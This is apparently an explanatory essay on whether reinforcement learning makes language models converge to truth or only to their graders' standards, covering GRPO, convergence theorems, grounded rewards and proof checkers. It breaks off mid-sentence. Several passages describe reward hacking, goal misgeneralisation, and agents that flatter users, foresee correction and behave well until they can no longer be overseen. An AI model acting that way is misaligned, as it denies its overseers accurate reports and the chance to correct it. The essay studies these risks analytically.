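# Does reinforcement learning converge to truth, or only to what is reinforced?

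## What reward does in training, and what it would mean to converge to truth

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. The method was developed on games and control problems. Since the arrival of ChatGPT, it has also been a standard stage in making large language models, which write text one fragment (a *token*) at a time by giving probabilities to what could come next. The score is a stand-in for what the designers want, which for many uses is a correct answer. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether such training leads to true answers or only to answers that score well.

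Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, repeatedly on a single algebra problem. In the problem, the pressure on a sail is proportional to its area times the cube of the wind speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.699, but the dataset's answer key has 12.8.

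Before training, the model usually got this problem right. Of 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, and only 6.3% ended in 12.8, which is not. At each training step the model made 1,024 attempts, and a program compared each final answer with the answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The key listed 12.8, so the model was rewarded for the wrong answer, and before the hundredth step nearly every attempt gave it.

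### Policies, graders and two kinds of reward

The *policy* is the rule a learner uses to choose its outputs. For a language model, that means the probabilities it gives to possible responses. The *reward* is the number an output receives in training, and the *grader* is whatever assigns that number. Here the grader is a short program with an answer key, but it can also be a person, a learned model, a test suite or a proof checker.

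Because graders can err, we distinguish between two rewards. The *true reward* is the score the designers would give if they could check everything. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses. On the sail problem, 12.8 has a proxy reward of 1, but its true reward is 0 if the designers want the cube root to one decimal place. The true reward also depends on what the designers choose to value. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a success if the designers care about answers, but as a grading error if they care about reasoning.

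Developers of language models get their rewards mainly through two procedures. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare outputs and say which they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The policy then writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the score drives the update. A frozen copy of the original model serves as an anchor. Training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from it, so that the quantity to maximise is

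$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities have come apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Nobody has a universally good reward function for a chatbot, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and the reward model's score is at best correlated with how good the chatbot really is.

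The other procedure, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a grader that checks the output against an answer key, tests or formal rules. The learning algorithms stay the same. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the change as replacing a learned judge with a program. The sail experiment is an example of RLVR with only one item in the dataset.

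### How the reward changes the policy

Most of the algorithms in use on language models belong to the *policy-gradient* family. In words: sample an output, find the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters so that this output becomes more likely, then move in that direction if the output did well and in the opposite direction if it did badly. As a formula,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

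Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, and the gradient term gives the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The update uses the reward $r$ minus a *baseline* $b$, usually an average reward. The difference $r-b$ estimates the output's *advantage*. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the expected update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy.

A stripped-down version makes the arithmetic visible. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study a learner that keeps one raw score, a *logit*, for each possible action and turns these scores into probabilities. With exact gradients, each step changes the logit of action $a$ by

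$$\eta\;\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ the policy's current average reward. Treat each final answer to the sail problem as one action. Only 12.8 earns anything, so the average reward at the start is 0.063. The logit of 12.8 then rises by $0.063 \times 0.937 = 0.059$ times the step size, and the logit of 12.7 falls by $0.578 \times 0.063 = 0.036$ times the step size. Other wrong answers fall too, but by less, because the model gives them less often. The better answer takes the hardest push downwards precisely because it was the favourite.

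Correctness can enter the formula only through $r$. Because the formula also has a factor $\pi(a)$, training barely changes the probability of an answer the model almost never gives, however well that answer would score. Wang and colleagues saw this when they replaced the answer key with a long arbitrary number. The model never guessed the number, and training did not converge on it.

The algorithm in the sail experiment was *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second large network to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and lets them serve as each other's baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

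$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers to the sail problem. With the answer key of 12.8, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. With a key of 12.7, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Sampled answer | Reward (key 12.8) | Advantage | Reward (key 12.7) | Advantage |
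|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 12.7 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 12.8 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives +1.5 and −0.5 in the first case. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

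GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, from the working to the final figure, and caps how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so when four answers share their opening steps, their effects on those steps roughly cancel, and most of the net effect falls where the answers differ. On the sail problem, they often differ in the last line, since the untrained model usually had everything right up to the cube root.

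Nothing in the algorithm makes either version of the table more "correct". In a discussion of future work, *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current methods "fully **TRUST** the signal of the reward function", and adds that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning. An idealised proof shows that GRPO raises the success rate above that of the starting model. Because the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

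### Learning by prediction

Language models learn in a different way before they ever meet a reward. They read a very large amount of text and predict each next token, and the training signal is the *log loss*: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Say that in some body of text 70% of the solutions to the sail problem end in 12.7 and 30% in 12.8 (invented figures). A model that gives 12.7 a probability of $q$ and 12.8 the rest has an expected loss of

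$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. A model that put 99% on 12.7 would pay 1.39. This holds in general. If $p$ is the real distribution of continuations and $q$ the model's, the expected log loss is the entropy of $p$, which the model cannot change, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is zero only when $q = p$. The best possible predictor reports the true conditional probabilities of the data.

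Expected reward, by contrast, is $\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)$, a weighted average that is largest when all the weight is on the answer with the highest reward. If the answer key says 12.8, the best policy answers 12.8 every time, whatever the split in the data was. A penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect, but probability still shifts toward 12.8. For the RLHF objective above, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The probability of answering 12.8 rises from 6.3% in the starting model to about 15% when $\beta = 1$ and 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$.

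Reward can in principle bring a model closer to the truth than prediction alone. Minimizing log loss leads a model toward the true probabilities of the data, but the data are things people wrote. If most people rounded badly, a perfect predictor would predict bad rounding. A grader with the right answer key can correct that by rewarding the right answer, however rare it is in the text, as long as the model sometimes produces it.

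The two signals also have the same mathematical form. *DeepSeekMath* writes each as a gradient, the direction that makes a piece of text more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. When a model learns to imitate human-written solutions, the text comes from people and the coefficient is always 1. Under GRPO, the text comes from the model and the coefficient depends on the advantage, which can be negative.

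### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Reinforcement learning does have theorems with the word "converge" in them, and the classic one is about *Q-learning*. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$, its running estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. (Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step.) After each try it mixes the old entry with the new evidence:

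$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

with $s'$ the situation it ends up in and $\alpha$ the step size. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these entries converge, with probability 1, to the values of the best possible policy. Once a learner has those values, acting optimally is just a matter of picking the largest entry.

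The convergence result depends heavily on its conditions. There must be finitely many situations and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. The learner has to try every action in every situation infinitely often. For each such pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$-th try meets both conditions, because the steps are big enough in total to undo any bad starting estimate and shrink fast enough for chance fluctuations to average out. Watkins and Dayan admit that endless trying is a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one. Their proof also requires the values to be stored in a look-up table. They warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly if the values are stored in other ways.

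Mei and colleagues proved a similar result for policy gradients. With exact gradients, a learner that has one logit per action approaches the highest possible reward, and after $t$ steps it falls short by at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability it gives the best action at any point in training. The bound is about $252/t$ when $c$ is 6.3%, and $10^6/t$ when $c$ is 0.1%. They also describe a case with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which two nearly identical starting policies behave very differently. The one that does worse starts with slightly more weight on the 0.9 action than on the 1.0 action.

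Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to networks with billions of parameters. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the theorems do not apply to real systems at all. But even if they applied perfectly, they would concern only how a learner maximizes whatever reward it is given. They neither assume nor prove that this reward measures truth. If the answer key had 12.8 instead of 12.7, both proofs would still hold, with 12.8 as the optimum.

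### Three questions in one

"Reinforcement learning converges to truth" therefore combines at least three claims. The sail experiment is useful because Wang and colleagues separated these claims by varying the key.

1. Does training reach the reward's maximum?
2. Does that maximum lie at the correct answer?
3. Does the resulting system aim at correctness, or merely produce it in training?

Training reached the maximum reward with each of the keys 12.8, 12.7 and 4, but not with the unguessable number. Whether it reached the maximum depended on optimisation and exploration, not on which key was right. The correct answer earned the maximum reward only when the key was 12.7.

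When the rewarded answer is wrong, a model can do better if it fails to learn that answer. Wang and colleagues tested each trained model on MATH500, a set of 500 other mathematics problems, where the untrained model scored 36.0%. The model that learned the wrong answer 4 scored 57.0%. The model that could not learn its wrong answer, because the answer was unguessable, scored 64.4%.

The question about aims is harder to answer because the reward depended only on the final answer to one problem and placed almost no constraint on anything else. The model trained towards 12.8 reached 74.8% on the other problems, and the one trained towards 12.7 reached 73.4%. The slightly wrong key therefore did no visible harm outside the problem itself, and the model clearly learned more than to say "12.8". Part of the gain had little to do with reward. Some of it came from fixing the format of answers, and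 a term that only encourages varied output, used without any reward, took the model to 63.4%. Near the end of the run with the original key, the model's working on the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the right calculation mixed in, while its working on the test problems stayed readable.

Benchmark scores show that a perfect training score is compatible with quite different behaviour elsewhere. They do not measure aims, but a perfect training score is compatible with different aims too. Turner gives the example of an agent that earns reward only by reaching a goal, where the goal is the only red object around. Training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, if a language model's grader is always right, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer this grader accepts" earn identical rewards on every training question, so we cannot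 tell from the rewards alone which of the two, if either, the model has learned.

There are three views, which focus on different questions. On the *grounded-reward view*, rewards that come from the world itself, such as from experiments that work or proofs that pass checking, lead a learner to truth because nothing else continues to be rewarded in the long run. On the *proxy view*, a learner acquires its grader's standard, including the errors, and more training only makes the match closer. On the *shaping view*, reward builds habits and dispositions into a system without becoming its goal, so the system need not aim at either truth or the grader's approval.

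## The view that rewards tied to the world lead to truth

The answer key that moved a model from 12.7 to 12.8 recorded what somebody believed about a sail. Suppose the training had instead used a wind tunnel, or at least a simulator in which pressure obeys the law given in the problem. The force on the 4-square-foot sail is 32.77 pounds at 12.8 miles per hour and 32.01 pounds at 12.7. A model that earned more reward the closer it got to 32 pounds would settle on 12.7, even if the key listed 12.8.

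The best-known defenders of the grounded-reward view are David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that an agent cannot collect much reward in a complicated world without learning how that world works. They also argue that reward should come from the effects of an agent's actions, because people's opinions of those actions hold the agent back.

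### Reward as a source of knowledge

In *Reward is enough*, the DeepMind researchers Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the first argument in its most general form. They propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve a single end, maximising reward in some environment. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, plan where to store them and remember where they are. It isn't rewarded directly for knowing these things, but it goes hungry if it doesn't know them.

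The usual alternative is to train each ability separately, for example by rewarding a system for labelling pictures of crocodiles correctly. Silver and colleagues think this leaves out why the ability matters. How dangerous it is for an animal to mistake a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming, and a reward based on survival automatically reflects that.

The reward does not have to describe the knowledge it leads to. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a company. Their real example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It discovered new opening sequences, though no part of its reward described a good opening.

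They offer this as a hypothesis and conjecture that trial-and-error learning will produce a successful agent in practice. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. The argument therefore concerns what a successful agent must know, not whether training will produce one. The convergence theorems help with that second question only under strict conditions.

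In the squirrel example, Silver and colleagues list social intelligence among the abilities that hunger demands, which the squirrel uses to bluff about where its nuts are. So the reward that makes the squirrel right about the nuts also makes it mislead other squirrels about them. Silver and colleagues' argument works well for knowledge, which they define as information internal to the agent, but it does not show that what the agent communicates will be true. This matters a great deal for a language model, whose actions are statements.

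### Human judgement as a ceiling

*Reward is enough* puts few restrictions on where rewards come from. It allows a kitchen robot's cleanliness score to come from occasional human inspection. Four years later, two of its authors, Silver and Sutton, took a stricter position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges whether a proposed action is good without seeing what happens next. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's consequences.

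People can still supply a grounded reward if they report a consequence they experienced, such as how a cake tasted, rather than prejudge the recipe from reading it. Other examples in the essay include a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor and the measured strength of a new material for a scientific agent.

Silver and Sutton claim that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. The policy-gradient formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy produces an answer that is better than anything the rater knows, but the rater thinks it is wrong and scores it below the policy's average. The advantage is then negative, so the update makes the answer less likely, and more training lowers its probability further.

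The height of the ceiling depends on what raters can recognise. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and a policy can learn from their approval to do things they cannot do themselves. The argument supports Silver and Sutton's first formulation, that an agent cannot get past ideas its raters fail to appreciate. Their claim elsewhere in the essay, that agents trained this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, is stronger than the argument supports.

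They also argue from history. An agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits. One trained on those from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making and testing hypotheses. An agent that never does this, however sophisticated, becomes in their words "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", and the same limit applies to learning by prediction.

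But grounded signals measure different things. The essay's list of them includes error rates and climate measurements, but also profit, sales and "likes". A like is a real event, and an agent rewarded with likes may form very accurate beliefs about what people enjoy reading, but it has no particular reason to write what is true. The wind tunnel has the same limitation. The force on a real sail grows with roughly the square of the wind's speed, not the cube, so a learner trained on one would arrive at a quite different number, which would be correct for sails but wrong for the textbook problem.

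### A theorem about competence and knowledge

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of the squirrel argument. The world in the theorem has a finite number of states, and an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it has at least two actions, and that it always sees which state it is in. People can give the agent goals, such as reaching a certain state or carrying out a list of steps in order. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also allow either of two lists. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth $n$, which means that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times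 the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or what goes on inside it, except that it never chooses actions at random.

They prove that the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct a world model $\hat P$ whose errors satisfy

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

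The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever releases a food pellet 30% of the time. The agent presses a red button to bet that ten pulls will yield at most $k$ pellets, or a blue button to bet that they will yield more. With $k=2$, the chance of at most two pellets is 38%, so a capable agent presses blue. With $k=3$, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it presses red. An observer who sees the agent switch at 3 can estimate the lever's probability as 3 in 10. With a hundred pulls, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is more precise. An imperfect agent may pick the wrong button when the two bets are close to even, which makes the switching point less exact, but $\delta$ limits how much.

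For an event with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have a fairly good model if it does so at great depth. At depth 1,001, its error is at most 0.065.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on experience from a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, as long as the agents did well on average at long goals, and the errors shrank with goal depth at the rate expected from the theorem. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*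 (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and shows that less general agents also carry enough information to reconstruct a model.

The theorem does not guarantee that an agent learns the truth about rare events or causes. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the error bound at depth 1,001 with $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.0015, so the estimate could be zero. When two features of the world change together, an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing which drives the other. Richens and colleagues also warn that they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model. They do not show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

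The most important exception is the short-sighted agent. If an agent must meet every goal with its next action, it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect. The sail experiment was much like this, if we treat each answer as one action. The model could earn full reward by giving one number, without knowing anything about sails.

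### When a false picture pays better

Natural selection is the oldest example of a reward tied to the world. The reward is offspring, and no judge assigns it. Many scientists who study perception infer that evolution must have given us senses that show the world roughly as it is, since animals that saw it wrongly would have died out. The mathematician Chetan Prakash, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and their colleagues argue that this inference fails. If they are right, a reward tied to the world does not generally lead to truth, even over millions of years.

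In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with a made-up creature that eats a resource called stuph and sees only two colours, light grey and dark grey. One version of the creature sees light grey where there is a lot of stuph and dark grey elsewhere, so its vision preserves the real order of the amounts. Another version sees light grey where there is a medium amount and dark grey where there is little or a lot, which scrambles the order.

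The payoff determines which version does better. In an invented example, little, medium and large amounts are equally common. If more is better, their payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. If a medium amount is best, their payoffs are 0, 10 and 0. Each creature learns which colour has the higher payoff and feeds only there. The table shows each creature's average payoff and adds a third kind of eye, which has a separate colour for each amount.

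| Eye | More is better | Medium is best | The two alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, order preserved | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Two colours, order scrambled | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Three colours | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When a medium amount is best, the creature with the scrambled vision wins. Prakash and colleagues point out that such payoffs are common in nature. People, for example, need air with roughly 19.5% to 23.5% oxygen and die with much more or much less.

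They then ask how likely a payoff function is to preserve the order of things in the world. With three amounts and three levels of payoff, there are 27 possible payoff functions, and in 10 of them the payoff never falls as the amount rises. With ten of each, this holds for 92,378 out of 10 billion, or about 1 in 108,000. Prakash and colleagues prove that the probability goes to zero as the numbers grow, and they prove the same for three other kinds of structure. The calculation gives every possible payoff function equal weight, but payoffs in nature are not selected at random. Still, the oxygen example shows that ordinary payoffs can fail to preserve the order.

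The group's better-known result is the "fitness beats truth" theorem, from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). It compares two strategies, described in *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework*. An organism using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world from what it senses, then acts as if that state were certain. An organism using the "fitness" strategy chooses by the expected payoff of each option, without working out what the world is like.

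Suppose a red berry has a 60% chance of being ripe, with a payoff of 10, and a 40% chance of being poisonous, with a payoff of −20. A green berry always has a payoff of 4. An agent using the truth strategy assumes the red berry is ripe, since that is the more likely state, compares 10 with 4, and eats it, for an average payoff of −2. An agent using the fitness strategy compares that average of −2 with 4 and chooses the green berry.

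The "Truth" strategy loses here because it ignores uncertainty. An organism that correctly believed the red berry was 60% likely to be ripe, and weighed the payoffs accordingly, would also eat the green one. The example is therefore much stronger evidence against treating a best guess as certain than against having accurate beliefs. It does show that accurate beliefs can be unnecessary, since an organism could choose the green berry by storing only "red, −2" and "green, 4", with no idea that ripeness or poison exists.

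That works until, say, the organism becomes immune to the poison or wants some for another purpose. Then its two stored numbers are useless, while the organism that knows the odds can recalculate. The main reply to the evolutionary argument is that perception that serves many changing goals has to keep track of the world, because no one can tell from a single payoff which distinctions will matter next. In the table, each two-colour eye does well at one task and badly at the other, and only the eye that distinguishes all three amounts does well at both.

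*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives an example that helps support this reply. The same eucalyptus leaves are food to a hungry koala, worth nothing to a sated koala looking for a mate, and deadly to a hungry person. The paper gets a single payoff function by fixing the organism, its state and the kind of action. But a real koala is sometimes hungry and sometimes not, so its eyes have to serve several payoff functions.

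The two sides also mean different things by truth. The three-colour eye succeeds with any three colours in any order, but Prakash and colleagues count its perception as true only if the order of the colours matches the order of the amounts. Richens and colleagues require only that someone could recover the facts from the creature's choices. This looser standard seems right for judging whether trained systems arrive at truth, because how a model encodes the cube root of 2,048 doesn't matter as long as it has the right number.

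The grounded-reward view therefore depends on training with varied tasks. Reward leads a learner to accurate beliefs about the features of the world that many different tasks depend on, but does not correct its errors about anything else. This suggests that a language model trained on thousands of problems with correct answers would lose reward for a general mistake about cube roots, but not for a single memorised exception, such as one wrong answer to one question about a sail. Varied tasks also do not protect against a mistake that the grader makes on every task.

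### Proof checkers as graders

Formal mathematics is probably the best case for the view. It has endless different problems, and whether a proof is valid is not a matter of opinion. Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules. A training process can then give a reward of 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for anything else.

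With such a grader, the mistake in the sail experiment could not have happened in the same way. To show that the answer is 12.7 to one decimal place, the model only has to prove that 2,048 lies between the cubes of 12.65 and 12.75, about 2,024 and 2,073. To earn a reward for 12.8, it would have to prove that 2,048 is at least the cube of 12.75. No such proof exists, so the model could not earn that reward, however confident the person who wrote the key was.

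DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early demonstration of what this kind of training can do. Silver and Sutton report that it started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs, written by people over many years, and that its reinforcement learning algorithm then produced a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. In 2024, AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Silver and Sutton add that it proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, as one would expect if human taste had not limited it.

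AlphaProof began with human proofs, so it did not learn from the checker alone. But these were a small part of what it eventually learned from, and its reward never depended on whether a person liked a proof.

AI systems have since gone far beyond olympiad problems and produced computer-checked proofs of results that had long been open. These proofs are reliable however the systems were trained, because the checker examines only the proof. For the same reason, the proofs alone are not evidence about training. A developer can use a checker to filter a model's finished work without using it to reward the model during training. Such a proof supports the grounded-reward view only to the extent that the system that produced it learned from a checker's feedback.

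According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi disagree. The Lean kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

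Suppose the person who translates the sail problem into Lean types a square where the problem has a cube. The correct answer to the mistyped problem is 16. A model could prove this, the kernel would rightly accept the proof, and training would reward a wrong answer to the original problem. Errors like this are not rare. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, meaning that they were true for trivial reasons, so a model could earn full reward for proving them without doing any real mathematics. (For example, any claim about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers.) Others were impossible to prove, so a model could never earn a reward for working on them.

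Automatic translation into formal statements introduces errors. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that translates a model's answers this way and then tries to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

People therefore still have to judge whether the problem has been translated correctly into a formal statement. But they have much less to judge, because they only need to get the statement right, and it may be a few lines long when its proof is thousands. Software tests also reduce what people have to judge, but they give a weaker guarantee, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. For most questions that people ask a chatbot, nobody has a formal statement to check.

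### The wrong goal from a real measurement

Silver and Sutton want to extend grounded rewards to everyday requests. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If a user wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be the user's exam results. The system would then adjust the reward over time according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and measurements of the world below.

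Critics who work on AI safety object that a reward can be fully grounded and still teach the wrong goal. An agent that maximises exam results could obtain the questions in advance. One that maximises a step count could have the user strap the counter to a dog, or could bully the user into exercising all day. These measurements are real, and the agent's beliefs may be excellent, since it must understand a step counter well to exploit one this way. But the argument from reward to knowledge does not explain why the agent would care about fitness rather than steps. Even a reward that is always right in training can fit more than one goal, as in Turner's example of the red object. Learning the wrong one is called goal misgeneralisation.

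The critics do not think the second level solves this. If every available combination of heart rate, sleep and steps can be maximised in some terrible way, a clever method for choosing among them does not help. An agent can also influence the user's satisfaction, by flattering the user or hiding bad news.

A single number may also be unable to express what users want. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw on a result by Bowling and colleagues, who showed that a standard reward can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences meet five conditions. One condition is that any two outcomes must be comparable. A user who wants advice to be both accurate and kind, but cannot say how much accuracy a given amount of kindness is worth, does not meet it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) also point to the limits of a single number in *Scalar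 reward is not enough*, their reply to *Reward is enough*.

Silver and Sutton respond to the worry about wrong goals by saying that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent rewarded for each paperclip it makes starts to cause alarm, the reward can change long before the agent has used up the Earth's resources. People already set one another targets and revise them when somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton concede that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment", but add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how fast such agents improve. A related reply is that an agent that never stops learning gets feedback on each new situation it meets, so its mistakes are soon corrected.

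This is a fair description of how developers fix faulty rewards today, but it relies on people noticing the fault while they can still correct it. Critics worry mainly about agents that plan far enough ahead to expect the correction and treat it as another obstacle to a high score. Such an agent might behave well until people could no longer correct it or undo its actions. The better an agent's model of the world, the better it can predict what its overseers will notice, so the accurate beliefs that grounded rewards are supposed to produce would make this problem harder.

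## The view that a rewarded learner learns its grader's standard

Silver and Sutton complain that a policy cannot get past what its human raters recognise as good. Holders of the proxy view extend this complaint to every kind of grader, including answer keys and measuring instruments. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training makes an output more likely when it scores above the policy's average.
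2. The score is the grader's verdict on the output.
3. So where the verdict differs from the truth, training follows the verdict.
4. So the learner ends up with the grader's standard, which is the truth only where the two agree.

Defenders of grounded rewards deny that every score is somebody's verdict (step 2). A wind tunnel, for example, measures how a sail performs without anyone judging it. The usual reply is that somebody still chose what to measure, and people can choose the wrong measurement just as they can make a typo in an answer key. This seems right, but it concedes that step 3 doesn't apply when a proof checker grades a correctly translated problem, because the verdict and the truth then never differ. Much of the disagreement is about how many questions have graders that good.

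Defenders of the shaping view accept that verdicts drive the updates but deny that this teaches the learner the grader's standard (step 4). A commenter on *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations produced the output, and that imperfect grading need not select a policy that exploits the imperfections. The sail experiment partly supports this, since the wrong key of 12.8 did no visible harm on other problems. But a single wrong key can hardly teach a general standard, so a grader that makes the same mistake on thousands of questions would be a much better test.

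Both sides also accept a limit on step 3. A grader's wrong verdict can move the policy towards an output only if the policy sometimes produces that output, as the example of the unguessable key showed.

### Learning not to see lions

The blogger Scott Alexander argues against using reward to train beliefs in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose you travel to Lion Country and a lion mauls you. The bad outcome should weaken whatever part of your brain came up with the plan. Now suppose you only see a lion, but having to run away ruins your day. If the visual cortex learned from bad outcomes in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and a lion would eventually eat you. Alexander concludes that reward must train the parts of the brain that choose behaviour, while something else trains the parts that perceive.

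He credits the idea to the first of the published dialogues between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky said there that a cat's visual cortex is not part of the machinery the cat uses to pursue mice, to the extent that failing to catch a mouse does not change the visual cortex.

The boundary between behaviour and perception is blurry. If you glimpse a yellowish blob, finding out whether it is a lion requires turning your head, a behaviour that bad news could discourage. Alexander thinks this may be why people who suspect they are behind on their taxes avoid checking. They might learn not to look even if reward trained their beliefs about taxes only slightly, and if it trained those beliefs completely, they could come to believe that they had paid.

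Several readers objected, and Alexander collected their replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One objection is that he counts only the immediate reward. If the fright carries a penalty of 1 and a mauling a penalty of 100, a learner that maximises its total reward does much better by seeing the lion. Another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning compares actions within a given situation. When there is a lion, running earns more reward than not running, and the learner has no reason to penalise seeing the lion.

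A reader who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments went further. On this account, the brain learns to predict how good or bad things will be, and then acts on the predictions. Q-learning has the same structure, since we can rewrite its update as

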